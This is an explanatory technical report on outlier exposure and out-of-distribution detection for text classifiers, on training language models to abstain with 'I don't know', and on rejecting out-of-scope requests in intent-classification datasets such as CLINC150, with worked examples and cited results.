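# Outlier exposure for text classifiers and training language models to say "I don't know"

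## Why text models answer when they should not, and how detection is measured

A text classifier sorts text into a fixed set of categories, such as positive and negative reviews. A language model writes text in reply to what a user types. Both tend to produce an answer even when they have no basis for one. A classifier trained on movie reviews will label a weather report positive or negative, and a language model will often supply a birthday for a person it has no information about.

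Researchers have tried to correct both faults by training models on examples where the right response is to express uncertainty. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) proposed outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to be unsure on a set of texts from outside its task. The counterpart for language models is "I don't know" tuning, extra training in which some questions are paired with an admission of ignorance and the rest with answers. This report discusses classifiers first because they are the simpler case.

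### A classifier has to pick something

A neural network classifier ends in one number per class, called a logit. A higher logit for a class means that the network found more in the text that goes with that class. A function called softmax then turns the logits z₁ to zₖ of the k classes into probabilities:

p(class c) = exp(z_c) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₖ))

Softmax converts a classifier's logits into probabilities between 0 and 1 that sum to 1 across the classes, with no term for "neither". Suppose a movie-review classifier receives the sentence "a bright, beautiful weekend lies ahead". Words like "bright" and "beautiful" appear in favorable reviews, so the logits might be 2 for positive and 0 for negative, which softmax converts to 88% positive. Logits of −6 and −8 would also give 88%, because the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits. Low logits for both classes may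 indicate that the text resembles neither, but that information is lost in the softmax probabilities.

The exponential also turns small differences between logits into large differences in probability. With two classes, a gap of 1 between the logits gives the higher-scoring class 73%, and a gap of 4 gives it 98%. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) gives this as a reason why classifiers rarely spread their probability evenly over the classes, even on unrelated input.

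They nevertheless proposed using these probabilities to catch such input. Their score is the maximum softmax probability, which is the probability the classifier gives its top class. If the score falls below a chosen threshold, the system flags the input as a probable outlier. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), the term "out-of-distribution detection" also comes from this paper. Input is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the model's training data for its task, and out-of-distribution otherwise.

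The probability a classifier gives its top class is a poor measure of confidence by itself, but it can be quite useful for ranking inputs. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, it gave its top class an average probability of 91%. Even so, a randomly chosen digit outscored a randomly chosen patch of noise about 90% of the time. They found the same pattern with text. A classifier trained on amateur movie reviews gave its top class an average of 62% on product reviews, and a movie review outscored a product review in about 95% of pairings.

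Confidence scores are more useful for detecting outliers that differ more from the training data. In another test, a classifier learned 15 discussion-group topics and was then given posts on five topics it had never seen. Ranking by confidence was right in only 75% of pairings. For a program that labels parts of speech, trained on the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on weblogs, the figure was 61%. Weblogs are written much like newspaper prose, and the program's average confidence on them was 93%.

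### Scoring a detector

Those pairing percentages are called AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of outliers caught against the share of normal inputs wrongly flagged at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a random outlier gets a higher outlier score than a random normal example. With maximum softmax probability, the outlier score is the negative of the confidence, so low confidence means a high outlier score. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

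A deployed system has to use one threshold, but AUROC averages over all of them. Papers therefore often also report the false alarm rate at 90% or 95% detection. This rate, where lower is better, is the share of normal inputs the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 90% or 95% of the outliers.

Ten invented inputs to a movie-review classifier show how the two measures work:

| Input | Kind | Confidence in top class |
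|---|---|---|
| Rave for a thriller | review | 0.99 |
| Pan of a sequel | review | 0.95 |
| Cheerful weather report | outlier | 0.88 |
| Review of a comedy | review | 0.86 |
| Review of a documentary | review | 0.81 |
| Toaster advertisement | outlier | 0.77 |
| Review that cannot make up its mind | review | 0.70 |
| Forum post about motorcycles | outlier | 0.66 |
| Soup recipe | outlier | 0.61 |
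| Bus timetable | outlier | 0.55 |

Five outliers and five reviews make 25 outlier-review pairs. The bus timetable, the recipe and the forum post each have lower confidence than all five reviews, which makes 15 correctly ordered pairs. The advertisement has lower confidence than four reviews and the weather report has lower confidence than two, which adds six more. In total, 21 of the 25 pairs are correctly ordered, so the AUROC is 84%.

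Measuring the false alarm rate at 90% detection requires catching all five outliers, since four would be only 80%. The threshold therefore has to rise to 0.88 to include the weather report. At that threshold, the detector also flags three of the five reviews, a false alarm rate of 60%. If it only had to catch four outliers, it would flag one review, a rate of 20%. The increase comes from a single outlier that the classifier misread with high confidence, and the AUROC of 84% does not show it.

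Real detectors have done worse than the invented one. On short movie reviews, before any outlier exposure, Hendrycks and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 61.6% for maximum softmax probability and a false alarm rate of 74.9% at 90% detection. Their tests had one outlier for every five normal examples. In a batch of 100 outliers and 500 reviews, the detector would catch 90 outliers and wrongly flag about 375 reviews, so about four in five alarms would be false. If outliers were rarer, a larger share of alarms would be false, even though AUROC and the false alarm rate would stay the same.

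*Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness* (Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues, 2020) uses the stricter 95% mark. Some of its movie-review classifiers had no general language training beforehand. When shown posts from online discussion groups on subjects like space and computer hardware, these classifiers had false alarm rates of roughly 100%, while flagging inputs at random would have given 95%. They were often more confident about the posts than about the reviews.

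### How a language model learns to guess

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they train a network to predict what comes next in a very large body of text, and it learns grammar, style and many facts. In fine-tuning, they train it further on a much smaller set of examples, usually prompts paired with the responses they want. Some fine-tuning uses reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own responses and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely.

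Unlike the movie-review classifier, a language model can write "I don't know", but training may not reward it for doing so. Suppose that every question in the fine-tuning set comes with its correct answer. Training then rewards the model for putting probability on that answer. The model can learn to produce facts that pretraining supplied. For other questions, it can still improve its score a little by producing something of the right type, such as a date for a birthday or a city for a birthplace. Putting probability on "I don't know" doesn't improve the score, because that is never the target.

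Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, call the result an intelligent "blind guess" and tested the idea on Llama 2 7B, a small model from Meta. To measure how unfamiliar a trivia question was, they sampled 12 answers from the pretrained model and counted the wrong ones. When they fine-tuned the model only on correct answers, it gave more wrong answers as the test questions grew less familiar. When they instead used "I don't know" as the target for unfamiliar training questions, the model gave that response more often as the test questions grew less familiar. The guessing therefore came at least partly from the training targets.

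Pretraining contributes too. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked an open model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. For arbitrary facts like these, they proved a lower bound on errors. If 20% of the birthday facts in the pretraining data appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong. The bound assumes that the model's probabilities roughly match the frequencies in its data, which pretraining encourages. They also point out that false answers aren't inevitable for every system, since a program that looked up answers to a fixed list of questions and otherwise said "I don't know" would never make one up.

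Their explanation for why guessing outlasts fine-tuning is the way developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right is then worth 0.05 points on average, and an honest admission is worth zero. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues checked, nine gave abstention no credit at all and one gave it partial credit. (Abstention means declining to answer for lack of knowledge or information.)

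They propose stating a confidence level t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t), which is above zero, the score for abstaining, exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9 a wrong answer loses nine points, so answering raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 90% likely to be right.

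Reinforcement fine-tuning improves reasoning but can also encourage models to invent missing information, according to *Abstain-R1* (2026). Recent commercial models still answer when they should abstain. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining, which the firm calls the hallucination rate. In *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026), the firm reported a rate of 54% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, down from 60% for the week-old model it replaced.

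### Four ways to be out of one's depth

"The model should not have answered" covers several situations, and research on one of them does not automatically apply to the others.

A weather report given to a movie-review classifier comes from a different source than the training data. It differs in topic and usually in style, and neither of the classifier's labels fits it.

Out-of-scope requests are a subtler problem. Companies build assistants that support a fixed list of intents, meaning things a user might want done, such as checking a balance or moving money. But a user of a banking assistant might type "how are my sports teams doing". Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), who give this example in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, define out-of-scope queries as ones that users may reasonably make but that no supported intent covers. They deliberately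 collected queries that resemble the supported ones in style, so these queries mostly lack the odd wording that gives away a stray weather report.

An unanswerable question is one that nobody could answer as posed. For example, "A train leaves at nine for a town 120 miles away. When does it arrive?" does not give the train's speed. Other unanswerable questions rest on a false premise or ask about something that does not exist. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) describes UnknownBench, a test set that contains both of these types, including questions in which its builders replaced a random noun with an invented concept.

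Kalai's birthday is an unknown question. It has a perfectly good answer, and Kalai knows it. DeepSeek-V3 did not.

Only the unknown question depends on the model. The weather report is an outlier for any movie-review classifier trained on the same reviews. The bank decides what its assistant supports, whichever model it uses. The train's speed is missing whichever model gets the question. But a larger model, or one with different training data, may well have learned the birthday, and then "I don't know" is the wrong response to the same question. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, makes this distinction formally, separating knowledge that a specific model lacks from what no human knows.

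Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, measured how much factual knowledge varies between models. They asked five open models about 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, sampling eight answers to each question. A fact counted as known if at least 75% of the answers were right and as unknown if fewer than 25% were. When the questions were in Arabic, 6.5% of the facts counted as known for the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma-4 and 12.9% for the 31-billion-parameter version. A list of "I don't know" questions made for the smaller model would therefore mislabel some questions for the larger one.

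Models from different families mostly lack the same facts. When two such models were compared, 75–91% of the facts unknown to at least one were unknown to both, while the overlap for known facts was only 16–61%. Most of the unknown facts are so obscure that every model misses them. Obscure questions are therefore a weak test of self-knowledge, since a model could correctly abstain on nearly all of them without relying on anything specific to itself.

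Aijaz and colleagues also counted how often models abstained when asked for facts they lacked. Llama 3.1 abstained on 51.5% of these facts in Arabic and 5.0% in English. If it abstained because it lacked the fact, the rate should not depend so much on the language of the question.

*Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, lists as an open problem whether abstention can be a "meta-capability" that carries across tasks and domains. *PhantomBench* (2026) notes, more narrowly, that a model's behavior on invented concepts may not indicate how it handles rare but real ones. Training can make a classifier less confident on the outliers in its training data, or make a language model write "I don't know" after the kinds of question it was trained on. It is less clear whether examples of ignorance teach a general boundary that holds for unfamiliar topics and new reasons for not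 knowing, or only refusal patterns that fit the examples.

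## Training a text classifier on auxiliary outliers

A developer can apply outlier exposure to an ordinary classifier without changing its design. They collect text from outside the task and penalize the classifier during training whenever it favors one class on that text. Hendrycks and colleagues kept these auxiliary outliers separate from those in their tests because developers rarely know what unusual input a deployed system will receive. They hoped that a classifier trained to be unsure about Wikipedia sentences would also be unsure about emails and restaurant reviews, which it had never seen.

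*A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Detection in NLP* (2023) groups outlier exposure with other methods that assume plenty of outlier data. Some of these methods add a reject class, but outlier exposure keeps the original classes and trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly over them for outliers.

### The training objective

Each training step uses a batch of labeled examples from the task and a batch of auxiliary outliers. For a labeled example, the loss is the usual classification loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class. A probability of 0.97 gives a loss of 0.03, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of 4.61.

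An outlier has no correct class, so its target is the uniform distribution, which gives each of the k classes a probability of 1/k. The loss is the cross-entropy from that target to the classifier's output, which works out as the average negative logarithm over all the classes:

H = −(log p₁ + … + log pₖ) / k

The full objective adds the two parts together:

loss = average of −log p(correct class) over task examples + λ × average of H over outliers

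The weight λ sets how much the outliers count. At λ = 0 this is ordinary training.

Suppose a classifier sorts posts into four topics (space, hockey, motorcycles and medicine) and receives a Wikipedia sentence about a medieval bishop. If it gives "space" 0.97 and the other topics 0.01 each, the sentence costs about 3.46, the average of one small term (0.03) and three large ones (4.61 each). Other outputs cost less:

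| Output on the outlier | Top-class probability | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97 | 3.46 |
| 0.49, 0.49, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.49 | 2.66 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.70 | 1.82 |
| 0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.44 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.39 |

The minimum loss is log 4, or 1.39, and only the uniform output reaches it. The loss depends on all the class probabilities, not only the largest. An output that splits almost all its probability between two topics, with a maximum of 0.49, has a higher loss than one with a maximum of 0.70 and the rest spread evenly, because the loss rises steeply as any probability nears zero.

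For each class, the slope of the outlier loss with respect to the logit is the current probability minus 1/k. In the first row that is 0.72 for "space" and −0.24 for each of the others, so a training step lowers the "space" logit and raises the other three. When the output is uniform, every slope is zero and the outlier loss stops changing the logits. The slope for a labeled example has the same form, but with a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. An outlier is in effect a labeled example whose label is split evenly among the classes, so the objective doesn't depend on why the sentence about the bishop doesn't belong.

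Detection afterwards still relies on the maximum softmax probability.

### Results on three text tasks

Hendrycks and colleagues tried this on three classification tasks. 20 Newsgroups has about 19,000 posts from 20 discussion groups, TREC has about 6,000 questions sorted into 50 types, and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) has about 10,000 short movie reviews labeled positive or negative. For each task they trained a two-layer GRU, a small network that reads a text one word at a time and updates an internal memory. After ordinary training, they fine-tuned the network for two epochs (passes through the data) with the outlier term included at a weight of 1.0. The auxiliary outliers were sentences from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles with about two million words.

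They then tested each classifier on outliers from ten other collections. These averages compare maximum softmax probability before and after the fine-tuning:

| Task | AUROC before | AUROC after | False alarms at 90% detection, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 82.7% | 97.7% | 42.4% | 4.9% |
| TREC | 82.1% | 99.3% | 43.5% | 0.8% |
| SST | 61.6% | 89.3% | 74.9% | 27.3% |

These are very large gains for two epochs of extra training, but the movie-review detector was still poor. In the earlier example of 100 outliers and 500 reviews, it would catch 90 outliers and raise about 137 false alarms. The question classifier would raise about four in a batch of the same size.

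The averages hide a good deal of variation between kinds of outlier. Papadopoulos, Rajati and colleagues (2019), in *Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, reprinted the results for each test set as a baseline for their own method. These are the false alarm rates at 90% detection after outlier exposure:

| Test outliers | 20 Newsgroups | TREC | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
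| Sentence pairs from an inference test (SNLI) | 12.5% | 4.2% | 33.4% |
| Long movie reviews (IMDB) | 18.6% | 0.6% | 32.6% |
| Image captions (Multi30K) | 3.2% | 0.3% | 33.0% |
| News from a translation test (WMT16) | 2.0% | 0.2% | 17.1% |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 3.9% | 0.4% | 11.3% |
| Web question-and-answer posts | 1.2% | 0.9% | 33.6% |
| Emails | 1.4% | 0.4% | 26.5% |
| Web newsgroup posts | 1.8% | 0.3% | 27.2% |
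| Web reviews | 1.7% | 0.4% | 41.4% |
| Weblogs | 2.4% | 0.2% | 17.2% |

The TREC classifier detects outliers almost perfectly across the test collections. Its training data consists of short questions, and little in those collections looks similar. The newsgroup classifier had the most difficulty detecting IMDB reviews and SNLI sentences as outliers. It easily detected posts from other newsgroups, which is a little surprising because they should resemble its training data more than the other test collections do. Perhaps their topics made them easy to distinguish, or perhaps the two newsgroup collections differ in formatting and period.

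Web reviews were the hardest outliers for the movie-review classifier to detect, which makes sense because they share the evaluative language of its training data. News and weblogs were among the easiest. The classifier may have partly learned to recognize writing like that of its auxiliary outliers from Wikipedia, which is also largely expository prose. That can't fully explain the results, because Yelp reviews read nothing like Wikipedia and had the lowest false alarm rate of all.

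These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because they all come from small networks trained on no English beyond a few thousand task examples. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) found that pretrained language models could detect a change of domain almost perfectly without any fine-tuning on the task.

### Outlier exposure for models without classes

A language model doesn't sort whole texts into fixed categories, but it assigns a probability to any text. A natural outlier score is therefore the average negative log-probability per word, which should be high for text unlike the training data.

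Language models don't always assign lower probability to outliers than to normal text. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, fine-tuned GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on ordinary sentence pairs and used the probabilities it assigned to detect unusual ones. In one set of outliers, the second sentence repeated most of the first but replaced one word with its opposite. Repetition is easy to predict, so the model assigned these pairs higher probability than normal ones. Its AUROC was 4.5%, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

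For models that estimate probabilities in this way, Hendrycks and colleagues proposed a ranking loss. It compares a normal example with an outlier and charges the model unless the outlier is more surprising by at least a chosen margin m:

loss = max(0, m + surprise(normal) − surprise(outlier))

With a margin of 1, a normal text with a surprise of 5.0 and an outlier with a surprise of 5.5 give a loss of 0.5. Once the outlier reaches 6.0, the loss is zero and training doesn't push it further. The ranking loss sets only an order and a minimum gap, whereas the uniform target in the classifier version specifies what the output on an outlier should be. This makes the ranking loss suitable for a quantity like surprise, which has no upper limit.

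The uniform penalty can also be applied directly to a language model's next-word predictions, because each one is a classification with the vocabulary as the set of classes. Hendrycks and colleagues did this in their tests on language models, applying the penalty to every predicted word in an outlier. The normal data was *Wall Street Journal* text from the Penn Treebank. The auxiliary outliers again came from WikiText-2, and the test outliers were web text such as emails and weblogs.

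Outlier exposure helped a model that predicted whole words much more than one that predicted single characters. The word-level model's AUROC rose from 81% to 99%, and its false alarm rate at 90% detection fell from 48.5% to about 1%. The character-level model's AUROC rose only from 77.5% to 86.3%, and its false alarm rate stayed above 80%. One plausible reason is that much of what a character-level model predicts is English spelling, which newspapers and emails share. Training such a model to be less sure about the letters in Wikipedia articles conflicts with training it to predict the letters in the *Wall Street Journal*. A word-level model can distinguish sources much more easily because their vocabulary varies a lot.

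### Controlling confidence on normal examples

Outlier Exposure with Confidence Control (OECC), by Papadopoulos and colleagues, keeps the uniform target but changes the loss in two ways.

Their outlier term adds up the absolute differences between each class probability and 1/k. In the four-topic example, the output (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) scores 0.72 + 3 × 0.24 = 1.44, and the uniform output scores zero. This term penalizes probabilities near zero less than cross-entropy does. The even split between two topics scores 0.96 and the 0.70 output scores 0.90, compared with 2.66 and 1.82 under cross-entropy. An earlier version of the loss lowered only the largest probability. It worked badly because lowering one class's probability could raise another's, which then became the new maximum.

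Neural networks tend to be more confident than they are accurate, so OECC's second change penalizes the squared difference between the classifier's average confidence on the task's training examples and its accuracy on them. If the accuracy is 85% and the average confidence is 95%, the penalty is 0.1² = 0.01, times a weight. Early in training, this term would keep the network's confidence very low and slow learning. Papadopoulos and colleagues therefore trained the GRUs normally for five epochs to reach a reasonable accuracy, then applied the new loss for two more.

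With the same tasks and the same Wikipedia outliers, average AUROC rose from 97.7% to 99.2% on 20 Newsgroups and from 89.3% to 93.8% on SST. On TREC it stayed at 99.3%, which left little room for improvement. The false alarm rate on SST fell from 27.3% to 17.9%. Most of that improvement came from inference sentences (33.4% to 7.4%), image captions (33.0% to 5.1%) and IMDB reviews (32.6% to 10.8%). The rate fell only from 41.4% to 36.7% on web reviews, and it rose slightly on Yelp reviews.

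In the SST results, the OECC figures for weblogs are identical to those for web reviews on all three reported measures, although the earlier method scored very differently on the two. This may be a copying error, in which case the average, which includes these figures, is also wrong.

It is also unclear which change helped on text, because Papadopoulos and colleagues tested the two separately only on images. In an image classifier with ten classes, the outlier term alone, which pushes predictions on outliers toward uniform, raised AUROC from 89.3% to 96.7% but cut accuracy on normal images from 94.7% to 92.7%. Adding the confidence term brought accuracy partway back, to 93.9%, and raised AUROC to 98.4%.

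### What the network learns from the outliers

Making outliers by damaging normal data would be easier than collecting them. Hendrycks and colleagues tried this with images, adding noise to ordinary pictures and using the results as auxiliary outliers. The classifier quickly memorized the statistical pattern of the noise, so it became unsure about noisy pictures but detected new kinds of outlier no better than before.

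This is an early, clear example of training that reduced the loss as intended but taught the network the wrong thing. The network learned a feature that identified every training outlier but had nothing to do with whether an image belonged to one of the known classes.

In the text experiments, too, the network could pick up easy cues to where a text came from, which made the resulting detectors weaker. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore had to preprocess the Wikipedia sentences to look more like the task data. When they replaced Wikipedia with text from Project Gutenberg, a library of old books, the average AUROC on SST rose from 89.3% to 90.1%. This suggests that the detector did not rely only on quirks of Wikipedia formatting. It could still have relied on a broader cue, since old books and encyclopedia articles both differ in style from one-line movie reviews.

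Variety among the outliers seems to help. In an image experiment, Hendrycks and colleagues got better detection with 30 classes of outliers than with 10, but little further gain beyond 50. In the theoretical analysis in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* (2024), more diverse auxiliary outliers lower an upper bound on the detector's error by reducing the mismatch between the training outliers and those the detector later receives. Intuitively, a single shortcut is less likely to separate all the outliers from the task data when the outliers are varied. Varying the topics does not prevent such a shortcut, however, if every outlier still shares one feature that the task data lack.

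Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, worked out what a perfect learner would do with the outlier exposure objective. Let q be the probability that an input came from the task data and not from the auxiliary outliers. Then the ideal output for each class is

p(class) = q × p(class, given that the input is from the task) + (1 − q) / k

The classifier's output is a mix of its usual answer and the uniform distribution. The weight on the usual answer, q, is the estimated probability that the input came from the labeled data rather than the auxiliary outliers. For example, the four-topic classifier's usual answer for a hockey post might be 95% hockey. If the post looks equally likely to have come from either source, the output for hockey is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.25, or 60%. If it reads so much like Wikipedia that q is 5%, the output is about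 29%, close to the uniform 25%, even though the post is about hockey.

The opposite error is more worrying. Suppose someone writes about cooking in the style of a typical newsgroup post. The post looks nothing like Wikipedia, so q might be 95%. If the classifier would otherwise have put 90% on one of its four topics, the ideal output after outlier exposure is still about 87%.

The formula holds only for an ideal learner with unlimited data, and it does not determine the output for inputs that neither source would ever produce. A bus timetable, for example, is unlike both newsgroup posts and Wikipedia articles, and a real network's output for it depends on the features the network happened to learn.

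Experiments by Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest that real image classifiers behave much as the formula predicts. They set the threshold so that a classifier accepted 95% of task images, then measured how many outliers it also accepted. On average across five settings, an ordinary classifier accepted 60.8% of outliers, and one trained with outlier exposure accepted 19.5%. A detector trained simply to tell task images from auxiliary outliers, sharing most of its network with a classifier, did about as well as outlier exposure, accepting 18.9% on average.

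The average improvement came mostly from easy cases. For a classifier of ten kinds of object, exposure to a broad collection of photographs cut the share of room scenes it accepted from 50% to zero. For small photographs of other objects, in the same format as the task's own images, the share fell only from 60.4% to 54.1%. When these two sets of object photographs swapped roles, the share rose slightly with exposure, from 80.6% to 84.6%. Class confidence helped somewhat on these close outliers, since the pure source detector accepted 77.5% before the swap, compared with 60.4% for the ordinary classifier.

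### Style and content in text

Many features of a text reveal its source. Arora and colleagues distinguish background shift, a change in features that don't bear on the label, such as genre or style, from semantic shift, a change in features that do, as when a text belongs to a class the classifier has never seen. To estimate how easy each kind of outlier was to spot, they trained a simple classifier on word counts from both normal data and outliers. For background shift, it separated SST reviews from IMDB reviews with an AUROC of 100.0% and from Yelp reviews with 99.8%. For semantic shift, it separated a news outlet's articles on its five most common topics from those on 36 others with an AUROC of only 72.0%, but it separated known from unseen classes of encyclopedia entries with 99.6%.

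The 2018 text tests took most of their outliers from entirely different collections. If word counts can separate two collections almost perfectly, a high AUROC on that pair is weak evidence that a detector can identify inputs outside its task.

For the movie-review classifier, it isn't clear that all the outliers were outliers in a useful sense. IMDB reviews are also movie reviews, with the same two labels. Arora and colleagues found that a pretrained classifier fine-tuned on SST correctly labeled 92.0% of IMDB reviews and 94.4% of Yelp reviews, against 93.8% on SST itself, so its confidence on both outlier sets was mostly justified. A GRU from 2018 would have generalized less well, but for any model, the scoring rule rewards a detector for flagging reviews that the classifier could have labeled correctly.

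Xu, Ren and Jia (2022), in *Contrastive Novelty-Augmented Learning*, ran a test that holds style nearly constant. They removed one or more classes from a dataset, trained a classifier on the rest, and used the removed classes as outliers. The outliers then came from the same collection as the normal examples and differed mainly in content. Their classifier was BERT, a pretrained network, and they applied the uniform penalty with different auxiliary outliers. These are the AUROC figures:

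| Dataset | No outliers | Wikipedia text | Real examples of the removed classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question types (TREC) | 76.6% | 85.0% | 99.1% |
| News topics | 76.4% | 78.3% | 98.8% |
| Emotions in tweets | 85.0% | 88.8% | 99.7% |
| Relations between people, places and organizations | 46.3% | 46.2% | 89.0% |
| Average | 71.1% | 74.6% | 96.7% |

Wikipedia text raised the average by 3.5 points, compared with gains of 15 to 28 points in the 2018 experiments. The comparison is rough, since the 2018 networks were weaker and may have had more to gain. But the classifier is unlikely to explain the small gain. The last column shows that the same network, with the same penalty, separated the removed classes very well once it was trained on examples of them. It could represent the difference in content, but training on Wikipedia text did little to make it do so. Still, the gain was above zero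 on three of the four datasets, so exposure to text in another style did teach the network something about content.

Developers don't have real examples of future outliers, so researchers have made artificial ones that resemble the task data. In *Pseudo Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection using Pretrained Transformers*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2023) argue that a network can tell distant outliers apart by trivial features, so training on them may not help. Their method takes a real training sentence and masks the words that the classifier attends to most, one after another. It stops when the network's internal representation of the sentence lies farther from the known classes than that of any training example. The masked sentence keeps the style of the task but loses most of the evidence for a class. During training, the method fills the gaps with random words so that the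 network sees a range of outliers and not just a row of masks. Kim and colleagues reported better detection than existing methods on several benchmarks, including some where the outliers came from unseen news topics.

Xu and colleagues instead used language models to write the outliers. GPT-3 generated new class names that could plausibly sit alongside the known ones, and a smaller model generated examples in the style of the dataset. Under the uniform penalty, these examples raised average AUROC to 76.0%, only a little above Wikipedia text, and reduced accuracy on normal questions in the question-type task from 96.6% to 71.3%. Many of the generated examples actually belonged to known classes, including about half of those checked manually in the news data. For these examples, the uniform penalty contradicts the correct label, so the classifier becomes less confident on inputs it used to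 classify correctly.

A looser loss avoided most of the harm. It works much like the ranking loss for language models, penalizing the classifier only when it is more confident on a generated example than on a normal one, so the classifier can remain fairly confident on a mislabeled outlier. With this loss, the generated examples raised average AUROC to 79.4%, and accuracy did not fall by as much as 0.2 points on any dataset. Average AUROC reached 88.0% when the same loss was used with real examples of the removed classes.

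## Rejecting requests a dialogue system does not support

The main practical use of auxiliary outliers in language processing is in dialogue systems. A banking assistant has to match each request to one of its supported intents, but users rarely know what those intents are. If the assistant mistakes an unsupported request for a supported one, it may give an irrelevant answer or carry out the wrong action. Recognizing the request as out-of-scope lets it explain what it can do instead.

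### The CLINC150 dataset

The usual test for rejecting unsupported requests is CLINC150, which Larson and colleagues released in 2019. It still appears in new work such as *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026). The dataset has 1,200 out-of-scope queries and 22,500 supported ones, which cover 150 intents in ten domains such as banking, travel and cooking. Each intent has 100 training queries, about what a team with a small budget could collect.

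Crowd workers wrote the queries. Some out-of-scope queries came from workers who tried to write one for a supported intent but wrote one that fit none of the 150. Others came from prompts based on topics from sites like Quora and Wikipedia, with at most four queries per prompt for variety. Only about 69% of the queries from prompts meant to produce out-of-scope queries were out of scope, so someone who knew all 150 intents had to check them. Supported and unsupported queries can be quite similar. For example, "Send a text to mom saying i'm on my way" belongs to a supported intent, but "create a contact labeled mom" does not.

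### The reject class

CLINC150 reserves 100 out-of-scope queries for training. One way to use them is to add a reject class, a 151st output meaning "none of the known intents", and train with the ordinary classification loss, using "reject" as the correct label for every outlier. Outlier exposure uses a uniform target for outliers instead.

Suppose an assistant supports three intents: checking a balance, transferring money and reporting fraud. After each kind of training, its outputs might look like this:

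| Request | Uniform target (balance, transfer, fraud) | Reject class (balance, transfer, fraud, reject) |
|---|---|---|
| "how are my sports teams doing" | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.03, 0.03, 0.03, 0.91 |
| "money left my account and I need it back" | 0.02, 0.49, 0.49 | 0.02, 0.47, 0.47, 0.04 |

With the uniform target, a confidence threshold of 0.5 would flag both requests. But the second is ambiguous between two supported intents, so the assistant could ask which one the user meant. The reject class distinguishes these two kinds of uncertainty and needs no threshold, since the system can pick the output with the highest probability.

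A classifier with a reject class still depends on its training outliers, however. An ideal learner gives the reject class the same probability that it would spread evenly over the known intents if trained with a uniform target for outliers, so a request unlike the training outliers can still get a confident wrong answer.

Larson and colleagues compared several ways of using outliers. These are their results for BERT, the classifier with the best accuracy on supported queries:

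| Method | Supported queries labeled correctly | Out-of-scope queries caught |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold, no outliers in training | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| Reject class, 100 outliers | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| Reject class, 250 outliers | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Separate detector, 250 outliers | 94.4% | 46.5% |
| Separate detector, 250 outliers and 14,750 Wikipedia sentences | 96.0% | 40.4% |

With 100 outliers, the reject class did worse than a plain threshold. It had as many training examples as any single intent, but it had to cover everything else a user might ask. The ratio of outliers to supported queries also matters. When Larson and colleagues halved the number of supported queries and kept the same 100 outliers, FastText, a simpler classifier, caught 23.2% of out-of-scope queries instead of 9.7%, while BERT barely changed.

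The Wikipedia sentences did not help BERT, although they helped three weaker classifiers. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the sentences, because the detector trained without them also had far fewer supported queries in its training data. Still, a classifier can tell encyclopedia sentences from short requests to an assistant by style alone.

### Requests close to the supported ones

CLINC150's out-of-scope queries are similar in style to the supported ones, but most are far off topic for an assistant with a narrow purpose. In *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?* (2021), Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues checked 100 of these queries and found only four related to banking and none to credit cards.

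They therefore built a harder test by removing five of the 15 banking intents and using those as outliers. They chose intents similar to the remaining ones, removing "bill due", for example, but keeping "bill balance". They then trained classifiers on five examples of each remaining intent, with no outliers, and set a confidence threshold for each test. The best classifier, a relative of BERT named RoBERTa, labeled 83.8% of supported requests correctly in both tests. It detected 97.0% of CLINC150's out-of-scope queries, but only 78.4% of requests for the removed banking intents.

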